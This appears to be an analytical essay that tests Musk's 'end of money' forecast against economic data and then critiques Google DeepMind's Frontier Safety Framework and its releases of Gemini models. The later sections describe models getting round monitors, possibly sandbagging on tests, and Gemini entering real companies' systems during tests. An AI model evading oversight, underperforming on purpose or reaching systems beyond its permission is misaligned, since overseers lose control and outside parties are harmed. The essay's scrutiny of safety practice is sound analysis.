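Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, studies an economy with AGI in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). In his model, machines can do any job given enough computing power, and the supply of computing power keeps growing. Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, which is the work the economy can't keep growing without. People may keep some of the other work.

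A worker's wage settles at the cost of the computing power needed to replace them. If replacing a bookkeeper takes $15,000 of computing a year, no employer will pay a human bookkeeper much more. Labour's share of total income falls toward zero even if wages don't, because output grows with computing power and wages don't keep up. If output rises from 100 to 5,000 while total wages double from 50 to 100, labour's share drops from 50% to 2%.

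This supports Musk's view that the economy could manage without human workers. It also suggests that nearly all income would go to the people who own the computers. The Mises Institute expects better machines to raise wages, as they often have. Khosla answers that earlier machines helped people use their brains, whereas AI can replace them.

American figures from late 2026 show little sign of an economy ten years from abundance. Axios reported in November that output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter (*U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). At that rate, output would take about 57 years to grow 11-fold, and growing that much in ten years would require 27% a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour was only 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the past two years.

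Labour's share of income fits Restrepo's account better. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the quarter, according to the International Business Times article *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*. That put 2026 on course to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929. But a small decline can have many causes, and workers still receive almost half of all income.

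Investors don't seem to expect the end of money either. SpaceX was worth $1.6 trillion when The Economist published *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*. If a company's profits grow by 5% a year and investors discount future profits at 8%, about three quarters of its value comes from profits more than ten years away. Investors wouldn't pay for those profits if they expected money to stop mattering in 2036. Musk himself says he is keeping voting control of SpaceX so that he can make investments that pay off in five to ten years.

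### The best case for Musk

A more charitable reading is that money won't matter for ordinary needs. People in rich countries don't check the price of tap water before filling a glass. If food, medical care, travel and home construction became that cheap, most people would think about money far less, even if a few still competed for beach houses. The household in the example could live as it does today on 29% of its income.

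The speed is also less absurd than it first looks, because robots could build robots. A million robots, doubling every year, would become about a billion in ten years. Such growth is hard to see in national statistics until near the end, so the figures for 2026 can't rule it out. The disagreement is over whether mines, factories, power lines and planning permission would let the doubling continue.

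Musk's forecast in Riyadh allows a rough check. He predicted that humanoid robots would outnumber people by 2040, with at least 10 billion of them. If the number of robots doubled every year to reach 10 billion, there would be 625 million in 2036, or one for about every 14 people. A robot working around the clock might do the work of four people, so these robots would add the equivalent of 2.5 billion workers to a world that now has about 3.6 billion. That would be the largest economic boom in history, but it would still produce far less than people could consume. AI doing office work would add to this, and Musk may now expect robots sooner.

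### How well people have predicted technology

In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted, in *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*, that in a hundred years people in advanced countries would be four to eight times as rich and might work 15 hours a week. He was about right on wealth, but people still work far more than he predicted. Altman told his interviewer that better tools could in theory let people work less, but in practice people seem to work harder and expect more, which helps explain Keynes's error. Musk's forecast can come true only if people behave differently this time, or have no work left that anyone would pay for.

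Forecasts of the technology itself have been more accurate in some fields than in others. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright checked the list in 2002 and judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely overall, but about 80% of those on computing and communications. This is a reason to take forecasts about AI more seriously than forecasts about living in space.

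Musk told Beddoes that the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions had been "remarkably accurate". The researcher Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to grade Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019, and they judged about a quarter true or weakly true and about two thirds false or weakly false.

Musk calls himself "pathologically optimistic", and his record supports this. In 2019 he said he was very confident that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the next year, but Tesla did not begin its service until 2025, and it was a small one in Austin. In 2017 he hoped to send people to Mars in 2024, which did not happen. Yet many people doubted that he could land and reuse rockets or sell electric cars by the million, and he did both. One commenter whom Lichtenberg quotes thinks Musk is often right in the end but 10 to 15 years early. That delay would move his predicted end of money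 to between 2046 and 2051.

Musk's AI forecasts have slipped too. In October 2024 he expected AI to do anything a human can within a year or two, and to match all humans combined about three years after that, in 2028 or 2029. In July 2026 he put the second milestone in 2031, about five years away and no closer than it had been 21 months earlier. The deadline for the first milestone passed in October 2026. That July, Musk had agreed that humanoid robots could not yet do assembly work.

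### The forecasts of November 2026

Several people who follow AI closely made dated forecasts in the months after Ibrahim's interview. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

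The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate on Patel's podcast on 27 November, the AI researcher Ege Erdil predicted slower progress. He gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. If Erdil is right, people will more likely than not still have some jobs in 2036.

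Ibrahim could use these forecasts as evidence for her own view, because they changed so much in a few months that we should doubt the next ones. Before the update, even the AI Futures author who expected such AI researchers soonest gave them only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Earlier in the year, Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

But the forecasters changed their minds in response to evidence, such as AI's rapid advance in mathematics, so they are not just guessing. All of them give a substantial chance to AI outdoing human experts within a few years. The gap between 20% and 65% is small compared with the range of probabilities that people give for extinction. Ibrahim's remark is too sweeping if it covers what AI will be able to do. It is stronger as a claim about how people will live, because that also depends on politics, who owns the machines,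 and what people want once they are rich.

### Does unpredictability count against both?

Ibrahim says that the future can't really be predicted and also that the odds of extinction are "not zero". These statements are consistent because uncertainty undermines a confident forecast but not the claim that something is possible. She is therefore not using uncertainty to dismiss the good news while keeping the bad, as a critic might argue.

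"Money won't matter in 2036" is a point forecast, which names one outcome and one date. "A 35% to 65% chance before 2028" is a range of probabilities. "Not zero" and "could very well be" are claims of possibility. Suppose someone thinks robots will take over most physical work between 2030 and 2080, with every year equally likely. The chance that it happens before 2036 is 6 in 50, or 12%. If they become less certain and extend the period to 2130, the chance of meeting the 2036 date halves to 6%, which is still above zero.

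Uncertainty about the future of AI is as much a reason to doubt "AI will kill everyone by 2036" as to doubt Musk's forecast. It is compatible with both Ibrahim's answer and the claim that "the chance of abundance is not zero". She would be inconsistent only if she had confidently predicted extinction or abundance.

Reilly takes the doubt further, asking how Musk can put odds on anything that an AI cleverer than all of humanity might do. Musk's comparison with Stockfish, a chess program that easily beats the world's best players, suggests that we can sometimes predict roughly how events will end without knowing how they will unfold. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will win, even though nobody can predict its next move.

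PYMNTS's *Musk Predicts AI Will Lead to Abundance When AGI Arrives* quotes Musk telling people not to worry about "squirreling money away" for retirement in 10 or 20 years. Following that advice is riskier than ignoring it. Someone who saves $5,000 a year for ten years gives up $50,000 of spending unnecessarily if Musk is right, while someone who doesn't save may be poor for the rest of their life if he is wrong. Underestimating the risk of extinction would be a much worse mistake, since nobody would be left to correct it. Grey and Segerie list unpredictability among the things that make every AI risk worse, because new abilities can arrive before anyone has built the safeguards.

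Unpredictability is a reason to doubt some of the benefits that AI companies promise. Ibrahim's example of curing diseases is modest, and people can check progress towards it. But she also wants to "maximize the opportunity", and the case for moving quickly depends on that opportunity being large. If the future state is unpredictable, nobody can be sure that it will justify the risk.

Ibrahim also needs forecasts to do her job. A government that expects AI to replace most office workers by 2030 should be planning now for how those workers will live, while one that expects it by 2040 can start by changing what schools teach. Ibrahim can prepare people for several possible dates, but she has to decide how likely each is before she can say where to begin.

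## What Google DeepMind does about the risk

One of the two questions that keep Ibrahim up at night is whether people are doing everything possible to reduce the risks of AI. Google DeepMind's rules for the worst of those risks are in its Frontier Safety Framework, which covers how the company tests its strongest Gemini models and responds to the results. It published the first version in May 2024 and the fourth, numbered 3.1, in April 2026.

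### What the company watches for

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, and a combined area for AI research and misalignment. In each area, Google describes abilities that would make a model dangerous without safeguards. At a "critical" level, the model could raise the risk of severe harm. Version 3.1 added "tracked" levels for significant but not severe harm.

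| Area | Level | A model reaches it when | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Tracked | It helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks doing significant harm | None set |
| The same | Critical | Its help to such people adds expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | Critical | Its help with high-impact attacks adds expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
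| Manipulation (exploratory) | Critical | It can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high, with severe harm a reasonable result | 2+ |
| Stealth and situational awareness | Tracked | Google cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control | None set |
| Speeding up AI research | Critical | Its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | 3 |
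| Automating AI research | Critical | It can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | 4 |

The last column refers to RAND's scale for protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Google added Level 2+, which aims to stop insiders and well-funded criminals, but not governments. Google accepts that a state might want to steal a model that is very good at hacking, but thinks stronger protection would probably sacrifice too much innovation.

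The stealth level matters most for the extinction argument. A model reaches it when it understands its own situation and can get round basic oversight well enough that Google can't be sure people would stay in control. This threshold is cautious, because doubt is enough to meet it. Yet Google puts the level in its lower tier. It regards stealth as the point where misalignment may begin to matter, and expects severe harm only from models that can also speed up AI research. That is defensible, since defeating a government would take far more ability than dodging a simple monitor. But it leaves Google with no critical level that directly measures a model's ability to escape human control.

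### From a test result to a decision

Before first releasing a new Gemini model to the public, Google runs "early warning evaluations", which test the model on tasks drawn from specific scenarios of harm, such as someone using it to help make a biological weapon. Testers try to give the model the tools and computing power that a determined user would supply, so that they don't underestimate what it can do. If the results cross an alert threshold, set slightly below the critical level, staff work out how close the model is to that level and draw up a response plan.

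The plan usually involves safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring accounts or checking users' identities. Google then tries to defeat those safeguards and estimates how much risk remains. For a model at a critical level, staff must also write a safety case, which is an assessable argument that the severe risks are now acceptably low. The release goes ahead only if "the appropriate governance function" agrees.

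Google does not identify that body. The Framework's one-paragraph governance section mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and escalation procedures, but names no person or committee. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside critique, welcomes the tracked levels and tighter security but finds the governance section thin and external accountability limited. It also notes that version 3.1 was the only one without a press release. The company instead updated *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, the old post in which Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) had announced version 3.0. An outsider can't tell from this whether a safety reviewer could block a release that Sundar Pichai wanted.

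When a model reaches a critical level, the restrictions apply more to how Google uses it than to whether Google keeps building. Google needs safeguards against misuse only before releasing the model outside the company. If the model could speed up AI research, Google also needs safeguards before risky internal uses, such as having the model do that research. Further development requires neither kind of safeguard. It does require security against theft, but Google can meet that requirement by matching the protection other companies give to similar models. These rules therefore do little to prevent any danger that comes from training the next model.

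Google's rules on misuse also let it consider what people can already do with other companies' models when it decides how much risk is acceptable. If a rival's poorly protected model has raised the yearly chance of a major attack from 1% to 3%, a similar Gemini model might raise it only to 3.1%, because the attackers already have what they need. Google could then count only the extra 0.1 percentage points. This is reasonable in that withholding Gemini would prevent very little, but it lets the least careful company lower the standard for everyone else. Google does not list rivals' models among the factors it uses to judge whether its safeguards against misalignment are good enough.

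### The numbers inside the Framework

Ibrahim's reluctance to guess fits awkwardly with her company's definitions of several critical levels, which depend on "expected harm". Judging whether a model has reached such a level requires at least a rough estimate of probability. For example, if a model's help would double the yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, that help would add 100 expected deaths a year.

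In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google called its estimates of harm highly uncertain but still useful for setting priorities. The same reasoning would justify giving a rough range for the odds of extinction, though with much less evidence than the estimates of harm, which can draw on tests of whether a model gives good advice about pathogens.

The Framework doesn't define "severe" by a number of deaths or "acceptable" by a probability, such as aviation's one in a billion. Google admits that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis", so two reviewers who agree on the test results could still disagree about whether to release the model.

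### The plan for misalignment

For more detail on safeguards, Google refers readers to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a long paper that Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in April 2025. They divide the risks into four kinds:

- **Misuse:** a person uses AI to do harm.
- **Misalignment:** the AI knowingly does harm its developers did not intend.
- **Mistakes:** the AI does harm without realising it, as when a system running a power grid overloads a line it didn't know was damaged.
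- **Structural risks:** many people, companies and AI systems produce harm together, though no single one of them is at fault.

Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment. They think ordinary engineering practice can deal with many mistakes, and that structural risks need changes that no single developer can make. This focus is sensible for a technical paper, but it means the paper doesn't focus on structural risks such as a race in which every company cuts back on testing because the others do.

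Google DeepMind proposes two main lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train the model to do what people intend. As models become more capable, people will find it harder to judge their work, so the plan includes having AI help, for example by pointing out flaws in another model's answer. The second is a safeguard in case training fails. The company treats the model like an employee it doesn't fully trust, limiting what the model can access, monitoring what it does and stopping anything suspicious.

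The second defence is useful even if nobody knows how to make a model trustworthy. It works best while the monitors can understand what the model is doing, and they may lose that ability if the model becomes much cleverer than they are. The two defences can also fail together, as when Anthropic's monitor accepted Mythos 5's mistaken belief that it was in a simulation.

Shah and colleagues give the permanent destruction of humanity as a clear example of severe harm. They also write that society, not Google DeepMind, should decide which harms count as severe, based on how much risk it will tolerate. Under the Framework, however, an unnamed group inside Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Alex Turner, who co-wrote the paper, later left the company and gave the one in three estimate.

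### Ibrahim's four-part approach, three years on

In June 2023, before the Framework existed, Ibrahim described her company's strategy to TNW in four parts: the scientific method, teams from many disciplines, shared principles, and advice from outside experts. She named no dangerous ability that would delay a release. This strategy was mostly about how to make decisions, while the Framework also describes test results that should change those decisions.

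She gave AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, as an example of using outside advice. The company consulted more than 30 experts before releasing AlphaFold's predictions. It had considered leaving out the low-confidence ones, but the experts advised keeping them, and low confidence turned out to be a useful sign that a protein has no fixed shape.

Google DeepMind still takes outside advice. The safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, released in October 2026, has sections on independent testing for weapons, hacking and manipulation. But under the Framework, Google involves outsiders only when it thinks this is necessary or appropriate. The internal review committee of 2023, which included ethicists, policy specialists and engineers, may still exist within the "governance function", but Google gives too little detail to be sure.

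DeepMind's record on the scientific method is more mixed. In its latest responsibility update, Google (2026) still describes its approach to AI risk as driven by research. Ibrahim also stressed peer review, which depends on publishing, but in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had begun to hold back some papers on generative AI for six months to protect its competitive position. Withholding a powerful technique from rivals may be safer, but it leaves fewer people able to find mistakes in the research.

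The clearest loss is the refusal to work on autonomous weapons, which TNW gave as an example of the shared principles. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI Principles a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons. Hassabis co-wrote the post explaining the change, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. TNW was describing DeepMind's own Operating Principles, a separate document, but the Framework now refers to Google's AI Principles and contains no ban on weapons work.

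That affects how far voluntary rules can be trusted. Google can revise the Framework as it revised the principles, and says it expects the document to "evolve substantially". Some revisions will be improvements, as the tracked levels were, but the company that has to follow the rules can also weaken them when they become expensive.

### The rules in practice

**Gemini 2.5 Pro.** Google released this model in March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it had promised to publish such information and be open about its risk assessments. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but Google had still not published a card a week later.

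When the card appeared later that month, Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, called it meagre and worrying. The company told Fortune that it would publish one fuller safety report per model family. Bankston objected that a version adapted for a particular job, such as hacking or programming, can behave quite differently from the original. When Google updated its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) in May, people had been using the preview for weeks, and the card scheduled the next detailed report for after the general release of the 2.5 series.

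Google reasonably distinguishes between testing a model and publishing the results, and a late report doesn't show that the tests were poor. But outsiders can check the tests only through the published reports, and the promise in Seoul was about publication.

On 30 September 2026 Google announced that it would not yet release Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model at the time, to the public. According to eNCA's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), only vetted cybersecurity experts would get access, to prevent misuse by hackers. Google was under pressure to catch up this time, so its restraint is better evidence of caution, at least about hacking, than DeepMind's decision to hold back a chatbot before ChatGPT.

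On 13 October Dragan and Popa (2026) presented the company's approach to the model in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages. Besides the tests for misuse, it includes a long chapter on loss of control, an assessment of whether the model cheats or oversteps its instructions, and a discussion of whether the model recognised tests and deliberately did badly in them. That possibility is one of the main reasons to doubt any safety test of AI.

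Google finds that parts of AI research are becoming automated while people remain involved, but that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". If that is right, Argon should fall below the critical level for speeding up AI research. Because Google is judging its own rate of progress, it has the best information but also a reason to prefer the answer that brings fewer restrictions.

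**Gemini 4 Carbon.** On 28 October, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced a still stronger model with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity and long horizon capabilities". "Long horizon" means that it can keep working towards a goal over a long task. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a dated list, had an entry for Argon on 23 November but none for Carbon. Google may think Argon's report covers the whole Gemini 4 family, and a missing entry doesn't mean that nobody tested Carbon. But this is the gap Bankston warned about, and readers would most want separate results for abilities like hacking and long tasks.

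In September 2026 Google also confirmed that Gemini had entered the systems of real companies during tests, as Anthropic's and Meta's models had. The Indian Express counted three companies and called it the "first known breakout by Google's AI". The incidents expose a limit of the Framework. Its main checkpoint is the decision to release a model, but the harm happened earlier, during the tests of hacking ability that help Google make that decision. Limiting what a model can reach, the second line of defence in the 2025 paper, is supposed to prevent this. Google was right to admit the break-ins, and the admission gives other laboratories a reason to check how they isolate their tests. But it is worrying that several leading companies failed at something as basic as keeping a test away from other people's computers.

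### Whether to build what one fears

On 14 September 2026 Bilal Chughtai, a research engineer who had worked on safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, wrote on X that AI "has the potential to kill us all" and that time to prevent it might be running out. He had left the company in July, according to Daily Maverick's *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026), a Reuters report. A few days before his post, Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, had put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%.

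In the first part of his warning, Chughtai claims no more than Ibrahim did, but in the second he adds urgency. As a former safety researcher, he knew more than most people about the company's methods, but he gives no probability in his post and doesn't identify a particular failure at Google DeepMind. The post is good evidence that someone who did this work was frightened, but weaker evidence about how large the risk is.

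Chughtai left and Ibrahim stayed. Critics of the AI companies often argue that anyone who takes extinction seriously should at least stop building the technology. The argument can run as follows:

1. Advanced AI has a serious chance of causing human extinction.
2. A company that builds more powerful AI raises that chance.
3. Nobody should raise the chance of everyone's death unless the benefits justify it and there is no safer way to get them.
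4. The benefits of building more powerful AI now do not pass that test.

If all four premises are true, Google DeepMind should stop. "Not zero" alone doesn't establish the first premise, but Ibrahim's signature on the 2023 statement suggests she accepts it.

**Others would build it anyway.** This reply challenges the second premise. If Google DeepMind stopped, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese laboratories would carry on, perhaps less carefully. Suppose five companies are racing and the risk of extinction is 10%. If the most careful one leaves, the risk might rise to 10.4% because the others have one less example to live up to, or fall to 9.8% because there is less pressure to hurry. With 8 billion people alive, that means 32 million more expected deaths or 16 million fewer. The case for staying depends on which estimate is closer to the truth, and nobody can measure a difference that small.

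Acting on the reply can also help create the rivals it describes. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI that year. DeepMind was already five years old, so it could hardly have been started to beat OpenAI. The reply is stronger now that several companies are close together, but DeepMind helped create that situation.

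Each of the five companies could truthfully give the same excuse, even though all of them would be safer if they slowed down together. If a joint slowdown would cut the risk from 10% to 4%, the presence of rivals is a reason to seek an agreement and doesn't justify racing at full speed in the meantime.

**Safety research needs strong models** because some problems appear only in capable systems. A weak model can't hide its aims from a monitor or break into a company's computer systems, so researchers couldn't have studied either danger properly ten years ago. A company with a leading model can also test safeguards on it before anyone else has one as powerful.

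This supports having access to strong models, but it doesn't show that a company must keep making stronger ones. Researchers still have a lot to learn from existing models, including why they sometimes behave differently in tests. A company could stay at its present level for a year and study them. Its defenders would answer that rivals would then overtake it and its findings would apply to outdated systems, but that makes the case for building depend on rivals again.

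AlphaFold is Google DeepMind's best evidence that AI has large benefits. It predicted about 200 million protein structures, and more than a million researchers had used their database by early 2023. Medicines that follow from such work could save many lives.

But AlphaFold predicts protein shapes. It doesn't plan, seek money or resist anyone trying to turn it off, so a society could have AlphaFold and similar tools without building AGI. The third premise concerns whether there is a safer way to get the benefits, and for some of them there plainly is. The company can reply that a general system would be useful in every science, including in areas where nobody has the data to build a specialised tool. That is probably true, but the people who would bear the risk have not agreed to accept it in return for those benefits.

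These replies don't settle whether Ibrahim should leave. She could think the race is a mistake and still believe that her work with governments and schools makes a bad outcome less likely. Chughtai could have decided that he would do more by speaking publicly, even if he thought his research was useful. Each person's effect on the risk depends on who would replace them and what they would do instead. The company bears more responsibility because it decides whether to train the next model.

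### The calls to slow down

On 28 July 2026, nine days before Ibrahim's interview appeared, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Someone could support developing the means to slow down, such as ways for countries to check on each other, without thinking that it was time to slow down.

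Hassabis had earlier thought that current systems did not warrant a pause, but when Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Hassabis supported him, as did Altman and Musk. These positions don't necessarily conflict, because a slowdown is less than a pause, and someone can think today's models are tolerable while worrying about how quickly the next ones will arrive. Supporting a slowdown also fits the argument about rivals, since a slowdown that covers everyone removes the fear of being overtaken.

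His support didn't commit Google to slowing down alone, and he had already handed over daily control of Google DeepMind. Kavukcuoglu, who runs it now, announced Carbon only four weeks after Google had announced Argon. A company can call for limits on the pace of AI development and still move as fast as its competitors without contradicting itself, though observers will learn more from what it does once limits exist.

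In November, Amodei made the proposal more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He suggested mandatory risk assessments, evaluators inside the laboratories, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. Such a wait would have delayed Carbon only if Argon was a large enough advance to count and Google used it to develop Carbon. Under the Framework, Google itself decides whether conditions like these are met.

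Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The objection has some merit, because large companies can afford inspectors and delays better than small ones. The plan could address it by applying the rules only to the most powerful models, which few small companies can afford to train. Amodei still opposes a general pause, so even the boldest of these proposals from the head of a leading laboratory would let the companies continue towards the systems that Chughtai fears.
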